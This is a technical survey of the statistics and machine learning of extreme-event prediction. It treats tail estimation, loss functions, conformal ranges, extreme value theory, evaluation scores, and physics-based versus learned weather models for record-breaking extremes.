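A once-in-100-years event has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. If the years are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in 40 years of records is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or 33%. Forecasters often have no more than 40 years of records. For example, *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training data for GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts global weather, covered 1979 to 2017.

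If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, simple counting over 40 years would put that chance at 2.5% if the event happened once, which is two and a half times too high, and at zero if it never happened.

A record without any failures does at least set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

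$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 trials without a failure, it could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a single failure. For the flood, 40 years without one are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 7%, or one flood every 14 years.

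A global model has more extremes to learn from, because an event that is rare in one place happens somewhere almost every year. A thousand unrelated places would have about 400 once-in-100-years events in 40 years. But neighbouring places share the same storms, so the number of separate events is much smaller. Pooling data from different places also helps only if extremes arise in similar ways everywhere. Camps-Valls and colleagues add that researchers can lose extreme values when they clean the data to remove noise and errors.

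More data would help, but new observations of rare extremes take years to collect. Physics-based simulations can add artificial storms, but these are only as realistic as the simulation. Changing the loss function does little to help. Giving the only flood in a dataset 100 times its normal weight makes the model fit that flood more closely, but it adds no information about the next one.

### Why squared error smooths extremes away

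Many forecasting models are trained to minimise squared error, and the best forecast under that loss is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose rainfall will be 5 units with probability 98% and 50 units with probability 2%. The mean is $0.98 \times 5 + 0.02 \times 50 = 5.9$. Forecasting 5.9 gives an expected squared error of 39.7, compared with 40.5 for forecasting 5 and 1,984.5 for forecasting 50. But a forecast of 5.9 gives no warning that 50 units might fall, and more data would only bring the model closer to 5.9.

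In this case a different loss solves the problem. Quantile training at the 99% level gives a forecast of 50, and a model trained with the log score to give a probability for each amount would output the 2% chance. Absolute error would not help, because its best forecast is the median, 5.

On weather maps, the same effect appears as blur. Subich and colleagues explain it by a "double penalty". A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place loses points once for missing the storm where it was and again for predicting it where it wasn't. A faint, spread-out storm scores better. To show this, they treat the outcome as a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1, and the forecast as another with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the outcome. The expected squared error is

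$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma = \rho$. If the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast varies only half as much as the weather. Real values would then be more than two standard deviations above average about once every 44 days, while daily forecasts would reach that level about once in 86 years.

Subich and colleagues changed the loss to remove this incentive. They split each map into patterns of different sizes, from continental to local. For each size, the squared error is

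$$(a-b)^2 + 2ab(1-c),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the strength of the variation in the forecast and in reality, and $c$ measures how well the two patterns line up. A model can shrink the second term by making $a$ small. The new loss replaces $ab$ with the larger of $a^2$ and $b^2$, so weakening the forecast no longer helps. With $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, a half-strength forecast has a squared error of 0.75 and a full-strength one has 1. Under the new loss, the half-strength forecast scores 1.25 and the full-strength one still scores 1, so full strength wins.

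They then trained GraphCast further with the new loss, which took about 26 days on a single graphics processor. Its effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale at which its forecasts have realistic detail, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds also got better. The network's design stayed the same, so these improvements are good evidence that the original loss caused much of the blur.

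A sharp forecast can still put a storm in the wrong place, and a single forecast does not give a probability. Subich and colleagues regard making forecasts sharp and building a good ensemble as separate problems. They cite Mahesh and colleagues (2024), who built a well-calibrated ensemble from 29 separately trained networks even though each network's forecasts were too smooth.

In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) say they have proved that all data-driven models underestimate record-breaking extremes, and that the shortfall grows in proportion to the margin by which an event beats the record. This can't be true without further assumptions, because a straight line fitted to data that follow a line will extrapolate correctly. They also report this pattern in existing weather models' forecasts, but minimizing squared error could produce much the same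 pattern by itself. If forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the best forecast averages 1 standard deviation above normal when the outcome is 4 above, and 1.5 when the outcome is 6 above. The shortfall grows from 3 to 4.5 standard deviations, even though more data would not improve the forecast.

### Gaussian outputs and heavy tails

A model that outputs a whole distribution can also fail if the distribution has the wrong shape. In the rainfall example, a network that outputs a Gaussian would learn a mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 6.3. It would estimate the chance of 50 units or more at roughly one in a trillion, when the true chance is 2%.

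Real data are less lopsided than this, but many quantities have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The table compares a Gaussian with a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation.

| Distance above the mean | Chance under the Gaussian | Chance under the heavy-tailed distribution |
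|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 741 | 1 in 144 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 617 |
| 10 standard deviations | about 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 4,800 |

If the data came from the heavy-tailed distribution, the Gaussian's 90% range would contain 93.5% of outcomes. A developer who checked only that range would conclude that it was slightly too wide. But with daily data, an event 5 standard deviations above the mean would happen about every 20 months, while the Gaussian would predict one about every 9,500 years.

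Generative models seem to avoid this problem, because they do not output a curve of a fixed shape. They draw random noise, usually Gaussian, and pass it through a trained network that turns it into a realistic sample. But Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that the network cannot produce a heavy tail from Gaussian noise if there is a limit to how much it stretches distances. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. If $T$ is the network's function and $L$ is the limit, then

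$$|T(z) - T(0)| \le L\,|z| .$$

Suppose $L$ is 10 and zero noise gives an output of zero. An output above 50 then requires noise more than 5 standard deviations from zero, which has a probability of 1 in 1.7 million. An output above 100 requires noise beyond 10 standard deviations, with a probability of less than 1 in 10²². In the heavy-tailed distribution from the table, going from 5 to 10 standard deviations makes an event only about eight times rarer.

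Jaini and colleagues also tested this with several normalizing flows, a type of generative model built from reversible steps. They trained the flows on 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed distribution and measured a tail coefficient $\gamma$. Far out in the tail, an event ten times rarer is about $10^\gamma$ times larger. The coefficient was 0.81 for the data (a factor of 6.5) but only 0.15 for one trained model (a factor of 1.4). The Gaussian noise that the model transforms also had a coefficient of 0.15, so training had not made the tail heavier. When they replaced the Gaussian noise with a distribution whose tail could adjust during training, the coefficient rose to 0.80.

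The theorem applies to the far tail. Over a limited range, a network with a large enough $L$ can approximate a heavy tail. Its samples may therefore have about the right frequency of extremes up to roughly the largest value in the training data, but too few beyond it.

Hickling and Prangle (2024) explain in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* that developers can either start from noise with heavier tails or use a function that stretches without limit. Pachebat (2026) uses a simple version of the second approach in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*. The method replaces each heavy-tailed value $x$ with $\log(1+|x|)$, keeping its sign, trains an ordinary generative model on the results and reverses the transformation on the generated samples. The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which a standard network can handle.

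On artificial data, this method usually matched the tails better than competing methods did. The abstract reports no severe divergences, but in the paper's results for the heaviest tails, up to 14% of runs were catastrophic failures. The other specialised methods failed in up to 59% of runs, although one of them did better on the smallest problems, failing in 8%. For somewhat lighter tails, this method had no catastrophic failures.

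If a model can only output distributions of the wrong shape, neither more data nor a different loss will correct them. Quantile training avoids assuming a shape, but only about one in 1,000 training outcomes lies above the 99.9% quantile, so the model has little data to estimate it from. Knowledge of the quantity being predicted is more useful. For example, if physics limits how large it can be, a heavy tail would give impossible values a real probability.

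### Conformal ranges at extreme levels

Split conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the tail, so it needs many held-out cases at high confidence levels. A 99% range needs at least 99 cases, and a 99.9% range needs at least 999. With 500 cases, the 99.9% range is infinite.

Even with 999 held-out cases, the largest error alone sets the width, so the result depends heavily on which cases the developer held out. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage across possible held-out sets. For 999 cases, the average miss rate is the intended 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the rate is above 0.3%. This matches the $3/n$ rule, which applies because the held-out data contain no error larger than the chosen width.

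Pasche and colleagues replace the infinite range with a finite one by extrapolating from the largest held-out errors. They use extreme value theory, which describes the largest values of a random quantity, and add a margin for the uncertainty of the extrapolation. In simulations where they knew the true coverage, the most cautious version reached its target on average in nearly every setting. Without the margin, coverage often fell short when there were few held-out cases.

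They also tested it on the river Aare in Bern, using 10 years of daily flows to set the ranges and the next 38 years to test them. At the two highest confidence levels, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite ranges. The new ranges were finite and met their targets with every forecasting model tried. The test is less conclusive for a 99.99% range, because the river's flow should exceed it on only 1.4 of the roughly 13,900 test days. Even if the flow never exceeded it, we could only conclude from the $3/n$ rule that the miss rate was below about 0.02%, twice the target.

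More held-out data would help, but a 99.99% range needs at least 9,999 cases, or about 27 years of daily records. Retraining the model with a different loss could make its errors smaller but wouldn't reduce the number of cases required. The extrapolation needs less data because it adds an assumption about the tail, so its guarantee is only as good as that assumption.

### Changing conditions

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. This assumption fails if the process is non-stationary, meaning that its probabilities change over time. Even a small change in the average can have a large effect on the tail. The table shows this effect for a Gaussian quantity whose mean rises by half a standard deviation.

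| Threshold above the old mean | Old chance | New chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 31% | 1.9 times |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 times |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 times |

A change in risk may not show up in the records for a long time. If the yearly chance of a flood doubles from 1% to 2%, the chance of seeing no flood in the next 40 years only falls from 67% to 45%. Forty years without a flood would therefore be weak evidence that the risk had not doubled.

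Data can help with changes that repeat. The Aare carries more water in late spring and summer, so Pasche and colleagues gave more weight to held-out errors from the same time of year as the day they were forecasting. Lasting changes are harder to handle. They left out all data after 1999 because of a major distribution shift, so their test does not show how the ranges would perform on the river today.

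Adaptive conformal inference, which widens its ranges after misses, reacts too slowly at extreme levels. Outcomes should fall outside a 99.9% daily range about once in 1,000 days. Even if that rate tripled, a miss would occur only about once a year, and the method would need several years to adjust.

Adding older data can make the estimate worse, because it describes conditions that no longer hold. Recent data is more relevant, but there is less of it. A different loss does not help, because it still scores the model on past outcomes. Outside knowledge, such as physics, helps most. For instance, warmer air can hold more water vapour, which is a reason to expect heavier downpours before they appear in the records. Camps-Valls and colleagues recommend hybrid models that combine data with such knowledge, but warn that when learned components replace parts of a climate simulation, it can become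 unstable over long periods and produce unrealistic extremes.

### Missing data or real randomness?

The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in the tail. Severe storms may really be more variable than mild ones, which would raise aleatoric uncertainty, and they are rare, which raises epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose only three past storms resemble the one now approaching, and their peak gusts had a standard deviation of 6 m/s. If peak gusts in such storms follow a Gaussian distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 3 to 38 m/s. With 300 similar storms, it would run from about 5.6 to 6.5 m/s. When data are few, the estimate of randomness is uncertain, so a model's split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends mostly on its assumptions. For example, the threefold gap between the two in Jahan and colleagues' gust network would be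 difficult to check for the strongest storms.

Camps-Valls and colleagues list this separation among the open problems for extreme events, and attribute the difficulty partly to networks with far more weights than the data can determine. Data on more storms would help. Until then, researchers can run a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of the results estimates how much such storms vary by chance, if the model's physics is right.

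### Explaining predictions that have few precedents

Feature attribution faces the same shortage of data when SHAP averages predictions over cases that match the known inputs. Suppose a model trained on 10,000 days forecasts extreme heat on a day when the air pressure is in the top 1% and the soil moisture in the bottom 1%. If the two were unrelated, SHAP would have only about one matching training day to average over, and a third condition, such as the wind direction, might leave none.

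Varying each input independently avoids the gap but, as with the two gust models, relies on weather that may never occur. For an extreme day, there are hardly any real cases to check the result against. Camps-Valls and colleagues note that explanation methods can give very different explanations, and recommend measuring how well each method suits a particular model.

An explanation can also reveal only the correlations that the model has learned. If every severe flood in the records followed both heavy snow and heavy rain, no attribution method can show whether the rain alone would have been enough. More records would settle the question only if they included heavy rain without snow. A hydrologist with a physics-based model of the river could instead simulate the same rain without the snow and see whether the river still floods.

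## Estimating and checking probabilities in the tail

Extreme value theory estimates the chance of values larger than any on record. It uses only the largest observations, because ordinary ones carry little information about how quickly probability falls in the tail.

### Block maxima

The oldest method divides a record into blocks, usually years, and keeps only the largest value in each. It relies on a theorem similar to the one that makes the Gaussian so common. Sums of many independent values tend towards a Gaussian under broad conditions. Under similarly broad conditions, the largest of many independent values tends towards a generalised extreme value distribution. After shifting and rescaling, the probability that the maximum is at most $x$ is

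$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

or $\exp(-e^{-x})$ when $\xi = 0$. The number $\xi$ is the shape parameter, and it determines how heavy the tail is.

This method wastes data. It keeps only 40 maxima from 40 years of daily records, and it discards the second-largest flood of a wet year even if that flood was larger than any in most other years.

### Exceedances over a threshold

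The alternative is to keep every value above a high threshold $u$. Results from the 1970s show that, for most common distributions, the tail above a high enough threshold is close to a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(Y > y) \approx \Pr(Y > u)\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets how far values typically go beyond the threshold, and $\xi$ is the same shape parameter as before. If $\xi$ is negative, values can exceed the threshold by at most $\sigma/|\xi|$. If $\xi$ is zero, the tail is exponential. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy, and far into the tail an event ten times rarer is about $10^\xi$ times larger. A Gaussian has $\xi = 0$, and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom has $\xi = 1/3$.

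To find the level that $Y$ exceeds with a small probability $p$, set the right side equal to $p$ and solve for $y$:

$$y_p = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\Pr(Y>u)}{p}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right].$$

When $\xi = 0$, this becomes $u + \sigma \log(\Pr(Y>u)/p)$. With daily data, the level for $p = 1/(365\,T)$ is the $T$-year return level, which the quantity exceeds once every $T$ years on average.

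Suppose 2% of days exceed the threshold and the scale is 1. For a target of 1 in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years, the ratio of the two probabilities is 200. With a shape of 0.1, $200^{0.1}$ is 1.70, so the level is $(1.70 - 1)/0.1 = 7.0$ above the threshold. The table gives the level for other shapes and targets.

| Shape | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
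| 0 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 16.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 13.0 | 61.7 |

If one unit is 10 cm of river level, a flood wall built for the 1-in-10,000 day has to be 77 cm higher with a shape parameter of 0.3 than with a shape parameter of 0. For the 1-in-a-million day, the difference is more than 5 metres.

The shape is also hard to estimate. Ten years of daily data give about 73 values above the threshold. If the true shape is 0.1, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.13, so a 95% range runs from −0.15 to 0.35. With uncertainty in the scale included, the 1-in-10,000 level could be from about 3 to 11. Forty years of data narrow this to between 5 and 9. These ranges are too narrow for a river, because high water lasts several days, so neighbouring days are not independent.

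### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold improves the Pareto approximation but leaves fewer values to fit. If the approximation is exact above $u$, it is also exact above any higher threshold $v$, with the same shape $\xi$ and a scale of $\sigma + \xi(v-u)$. Statisticians therefore plot the estimated shape against the threshold and look for the lowest threshold above which the estimate stays roughly constant. Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, point out that one cannot choose the threshold with the lowest loss, because the loss at each threshold is computed on a different set of data.

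The approximation can improve very slowly as the threshold rises. A Gaussian's tail has shape 0 in the limit, but it curves like a tail of shape −0.15 just above the 98th percentile and like one of shape −0.06 just above the 99.99th. A fit at the 98th percentile would therefore tend to imply a largest possible value, although a Gaussian has none.

No choice of threshold can correct for a change in the river. Pasche and Engelke estimated the 100-year return level of the Aare in Bern from data for 1930 to 1958. The estimate stayed fairly stable as they added later years, until 1999. From 1999 on, the river exceeded the original estimate several times, and an analysis that included the new floods gave a much higher level. Swiss authorities also report a break in the river's extremes in the 1990s but have not identified a clear cause.

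### Neural networks that predict the tail

A fixed return level also cannot tell a city whether tomorrow is dangerous. Pasche and Engelke therefore let the tail depend on recent weather. Their method has two steps:

1. A neural network predicts the 80% quantile of tomorrow's flow. This quantile serves as a threshold that changes from day to day.
2. A second network, trained only on days when the flow exceeded that threshold, predicts the scale and shape of the tail above it. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the generalised Pareto distribution.

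The return-level formula then converts these outputs into any extreme quantile, or into the chance of exceeding a given flow. Small errors in the shape can make training unstable, so Pasche and Engelke recommend limiting it to a range such as −0.5 to 0.7. The developer can also hold the shape constant and let only the scale vary.

In a simulation with 7,000 training days, their network predicted extreme quantiles more accurately than the competing methods. But the true shape parameter was 0 for every input, and the selected network kept its shape parameter constant, so this test shows only that a network can learn a changing scale. Pasche and colleagues report that the network also did best on a benchmark in which the heaviness of the tail varied with the inputs.

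For the Aare, Pasche and Engelke trained the networks on data up to 1958 and tested them on later data up to 2014. The inputs were the previous ten days of rainfall at six stations and of river flow at Bern and one station upstream. In August 2005 Bern had its largest flood since records began. On the day before the river first passed its old 100-year level, the network's forecast gave about a 2.5% chance of that happening, 920 times the usual 1 in 36,500. That increase is a strong reason to pay attention, although a flood was still unlikely according to the forecast.

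Pasche and Engelke give the example of a rule that issues a warning whenever the chance is 100 times its usual value. It would have given timely warning of all four episodes in the test period when the river exceeded the old 100-year level, while issuing an average of 1.3 warnings a year. That is about 73 warnings in 56 years, most of them false alarms, which may be acceptable if a warning only means checking the flood barriers. But with only four episodes to judge from, the share of floods the rule would catch in the long run could be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The Swiss authorities' warnings in 2005 came too late, but their exact forecasts are not available for a direct comparison.

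This approach assumes that the link between weather and floods stays the same. The networks needed no retraining after the break in the 1990s, which suggests that their inputs captured much of the change. The inputs might not capture a new dam or a redirected channel.

### Extrapolating a model's errors

Extreme conformal prediction applies the same formula to a model's held-out errors. Pasche and colleagues fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the largest 5% of these errors. With 1,000 held-out cases, that is only 50 errors.

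The safety margin comes from a confidence interval. A 99.9% range uses the upper end of a 99.95% confidence interval for the 99.95% quantile of the errors. Multiplying the two levels gives 99.9%, so the range reaches its target if the confidence interval is reliable.

The margin is necessary because mistakes in an extreme limit do not cancel out. Suppose a tail is exponential with scale 1, and the estimated 99.9% limit is equally likely to be one unit too low or one unit too high. The miss rate is 0.27% when the limit is too low and 0.04% when it is too high. The average is 0.15%, about 50% above the intended 0.1%, even though the limit is right on average.

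However, the ranges can be wider than necessary. In simulations with Gaussian noise, every version with a margin covered more outcomes than it needed to. The most cautious version also had numerical problems in up to 85% of runs with 1,000 held-out cases and a target of 99.999%, but none with 10,000 cases. On the Aare, the method did better than ordinary conformal prediction even at some levels where the ordinary ranges were finite. At those levels, ordinary conformal prediction made the original forecasts' coverage worse.

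The method also gives up the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, which Pasche and colleagues call unavoidable for any quantile beyond the data.

### Making a simulator produce rare events

Someone with a realistic simulator can estimate a rare probability without assuming a shape for the tail, but simply running the simulator repeatedly and counting how often the event occurs is slow. Estimating a probability $p$ with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about $100/p$ runs this way. If a structure fails when a Gaussian load exceeds 5 standard deviations, which has a 1 in 3.5 million chance, that means about 350 million runs.

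Importance sampling draws the inputs from a distribution that makes failures common, then corrects for this by weighting the results. The user could draw loads from a Gaussian centred on 5, so that about half of the runs fail. Each failure at load $x$ then gets a weight equal to the true density divided by the sampling density, which is $e^{12.5-5x}$. Adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by the total number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. About 570 runs are enough for the same 10% error.

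This saving depends on knowing where failures happen. If the structure also fails at loads below −5, runs centred on 5 will almost never include those failures. The estimate will then be half the true probability, and repeated estimates will agree closely, so their spread won't reveal the error.

Splitting is useful when an event builds up over time and nobody knows which inputs cause it. The user sets intermediate levels, such as increasing water heights. When a run reaches the first level, the program copies its state and continues each copy with different random numbers. It repeats this at each level, then estimates the event's probability by multiplying together the fractions of runs that get from one level to the next.

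For example, if a flood has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the user might divide the path to it into four stages that each have a 10% chance. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative error is about 19% in the ideal case. Simple repetition would need about 280,000 runs to match this, and with the same total of 4,000 runs it would have a 67% chance of producing no flood. In practice, the error from splitting is larger because copies of the same run share a history. Splitting also fails if the levels are a poor measure of progress. For instance, splitting on water height would rarely find a dam that bursts suddenly from a crack while the water is low.

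With either method, the answer is only as good as the simulator.

### Choosing training data for the tail

Uncertainty estimates can also help a developer choose which existing cases to train on. Champenois and Sapsis, in *What are the most informative data points for predicting extreme events?*, start with a small random training set and repeatedly add the cases with the highest score

$$q(x) = \sigma^2(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{p(\hat y(x))}.$$

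Here $\sigma^2(x)$ is the disagreement between ensemble members, $p(x)$ is how common the input is, and $p(\hat y(x))$ is how common the predicted outcome is. Suppose the ensemble is equally unsure about two cases. The first has an input density of 0.2 and an outcome density of 0.4, so the ratio $p(x)/p(\hat y(x))$ is 0.5. The second has an input density of 0.01 and an outcome density of 0.001, so its ratio is 10. The second case goes into the training set first, even though its input is much rarer.

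Champenois and Sapsis tested likelihood-weighted selection on a model of waves that occasionally grow very large, using up to 1,500 training cases out of about 100,000. It reproduced the tail of the wave-height distribution better than random selection or selection by uncertainty alone. The comparison with uncertainty alone is easier to interpret, because random selection drew from a different pool of cases. They chose that pool because random selection did even worse with the other one.

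They also tested the method on a network that corrects a coarse climate model, using at most 750 of 29,200 global snapshots. The method beat random selection in the tails for all three quantities tested, including temperature in Paris and humidity in Ankara. Its mean squared error was about the same as random selection's for temperature but worse for humidity. A developer who also needs good forecasts on ordinary days should check mean squared error as well as performance in the tails.

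The selected cases made physical sense. One weather pattern, resembling a dome of hot air over France, accounted for 13% of all snapshots but 37% of those selected for Paris. However, Champenois and Sapsis compared the results with the same network's output when trained on all the data, not with observations. The experiment therefore shows that a small, well-chosen subset can replace most of the dataset, but not that training on the full dataset produces an accurate tail.

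### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts of extremes only on the days when extremes occurred rewards forecasters who always predict disaster, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose 10 of 1,000 days have floods. The table gives the Brier scores of three forecasters, where lower is better. The third forecasts a 50% chance of a flood on 16 days, 8 of which have floods, and a 0.2% chance on the rest.

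| Forecast chance of a flood | Score on the 10 flood days | Score on all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.01 | 0.802 |
| Always 1% | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| 50% or 0.2% | 0.40 | 0.0060 |

The forecaster who always says 90% gets a nearly perfect score on flood days but is by far the worst overall. The Brier score is proper, but it loses that property when the evaluator selects days by their outcome. When only flood days are scored, the best strategy is to forecast a flood every time. Selecting days by something known in advance, such as the forecast or the season, avoids this problem.

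### Threshold-weighted scores

A better way to emphasise extremes is to keep all the days and change what the score measures. A weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) counts some thresholds more than others:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

If $w(z) = 1$ above a level $q$ and 0 below it, only the forecast's probabilities above $q$ affect the score. The score remains proper because the evaluator chooses the weights before seeing the outcomes.

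Suppose there is a 10% chance of 60 mm of rain, and otherwise less than 50 mm falls. The table gives the weighted scores for $q = 50$.

| Forecast | Score if it stays below 50 mm | Score if 60 mm falls | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 60 mm | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| No chance above 50 mm | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 60 mm for certain | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |

The correct forecast has the best expected score, and predicting disaster has the worst. But the correct forecast scores only slightly better than one that rules out heavy rain. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error after about 140 independent days. If the chance of 60 mm were 1 in 1,000, this would take about 16,000 days, or 44 years. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

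### What no expected score can distinguish

Even with unlimited data, we could not use scores to answer every question about the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper scoring rule, two forecasts can have almost the same expected score but completely different tails. Taillardat and colleagues had earlier shown this for the weighted CRPS.

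The proof uses the forecast $\lambda F + (1-\lambda)G$, where $G is the true distribution and $F$ has a heavier tail. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the forecast's expected score approaches the best possible score. But for any $\lambda$ above zero, its far tail is as heavy as that of $F$, because $F$ eventually outweighs $G$ however small $\lambda$ is.

Suppose $G$ is Gaussian and $F$ is a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the mixture's expected CRPS exceeds the best possible value by only a millionth as much as $F$'s does. Yet the mixture gives a 1 in 4.8 million chance of a value at least 10 standard deviations above the mean, while the Gaussian gives about 1 in 10²³. The shape parameter is 0 for the Gaussian and 1/3 for the mixture.

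Asking forecasters to report the shape itself does not help, because no score makes the true shape the best report in every case. If one did, reporting 0 for Gaussian data would beat reporting 1/3 by some margin. Mixing in a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution with shape 1/3 changes the true shape to 1/3 but hardly changes the expected scores, so reporting 0 would still score better. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no such score exists for the shape or for the largest possible value. Under mild conditions, scoring the shape together with any finite number of other quantities does not help either.

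These results concern the limit of the tail, so many useful comparisons are still possible. With enough data, a proper score can compare forecasts of the chance of exceeding 50 mm, and the quantile loss can compare estimates of the 99.9% quantile. But a good score up to the largest observed flood does not confirm the shape parameter used to extend the forecast to a flood twice as large. That parameter needs other evidence, such as the stability of its estimate across thresholds, records from similar rivers, or physical limits.

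### Tail calibration

Calibration checks can also miss errors in the tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives an example of a forecast that has a perfectly flat PIT histogram but the wrong tail. The forecaster averages the true distribution with a copy of it shifted by one unit, up or down at random. The errors from the two shifts cancel over all outcomes but not in the tail, where an upward shift adds far more probability than a downward shift removes. If the true distribution is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the forecaster gives a value more than 4 units above the true mean an average chance of 1 in 2,800, compared with a true chance of 1 in 32,000.

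A check of tail calibration looks only at what the forecasts imply above a high threshold, and it has two parts. The first compares how many outcomes exceeded the threshold with how many the forecasts predicted. The second takes the outcomes that did exceed it and asks whether they were as large as forecast. For each one, it computes

$$\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)},$$

where $t$ is the threshold. These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

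Suppose that over 10,000 days the forecast chances of more than 50 mm of rain add up to 40, but 80 such days occur. An ordinary PIT histogram with 20 bars might show 540 outcomes in the top bar instead of 500, an excess of less than two standard deviations that is easy to dismiss. The forecasts clearly fail the first part of the tail check, though, because heavy rain occurs twice as often as they predict. If 60 of the 80 PIT values conditional on exceeding 50 mm are above 0.5, the forecasts also underestimate how severe heavy rain is.

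The second part selects days by their outcome, so on its own it would have the same weakness as scoring only the flood days. A forecaster who predicted heavy rain every day could pass it. This forecaster would fail the first part, because they would predict far too many heavy rain days.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that a forecast can also be calibrated in the tail but not overall, so developers need to check both. It proposes adding a penalty for tail miscalibration, with an adjustable weight, to the training loss. Because the penalty can only use exceedances in the training data, it can correct a model that gets the known extremes wrong but can't measure miscalibration above the largest observation.

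## Weather models and record-breaking events

Weather forecasting is the best-studied test of how well models predict extremes. Forecasters cover the whole globe every day and can check their forecasts within two weeks, so events that are rare in any one place still add up to thousands of cases a year. In 2026, one group of researchers found that a physics-based model forecast record-breaking weather better than learned models did, and another group found the opposite. The two groups compared different kinds of forecast and counted different events as records, so their results conflict less than their papers' titles suggest.

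### How weather models make forecasts

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, starting from an estimate of the current weather. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. The network takes the current state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state usually six hours later, and then uses its own output as the next input until the forecast reaches ten days or more. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

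Small errors in the starting estimate grow quickly, so forecasters also run ensembles. The European weather centre ECMWF produces its ensemble, IFS-ENS, by running its physics-based model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. Developers can vary a learned model's starting conditions in the same way, or train the network to be probabilistic, so that each run produces a different plausible forecast. GenCast uses the second method, turning random noise into weather maps. FGN combines four separately trained networks and adds random variation inside each one.

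### Local records since 1979

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested single forecasts in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind from 1979 to 2017. Any more extreme value in 2020 counted as a record. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one in 1,100 of the temperatures they checked was a heat record.

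One study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi, but not Pangu-Weather, predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for short-range forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

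The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far the weather went beyond the old record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. However, training on squared error can produce much the same pattern without a cap, so the growing errors are only weak evidence of one. Neighbouring cells also tend to break records together, so the number of independent events is far smaller than 162,751.

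In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, who co-led the study from Geneva, called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Missed records and false alarms

Measuring errors only where records occurred ignores false alarms, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore added two checks. In the first, they raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by varying amounts and compared the share of actual records that it forecast with the share of its forecast records that occurred. HRES did better than every learned model. In the second, they selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, and HRES again had smaller errors than GraphCast. However, a case qualified only if both models forecast a record, so this check left out every false alarm that HRES alone raised.

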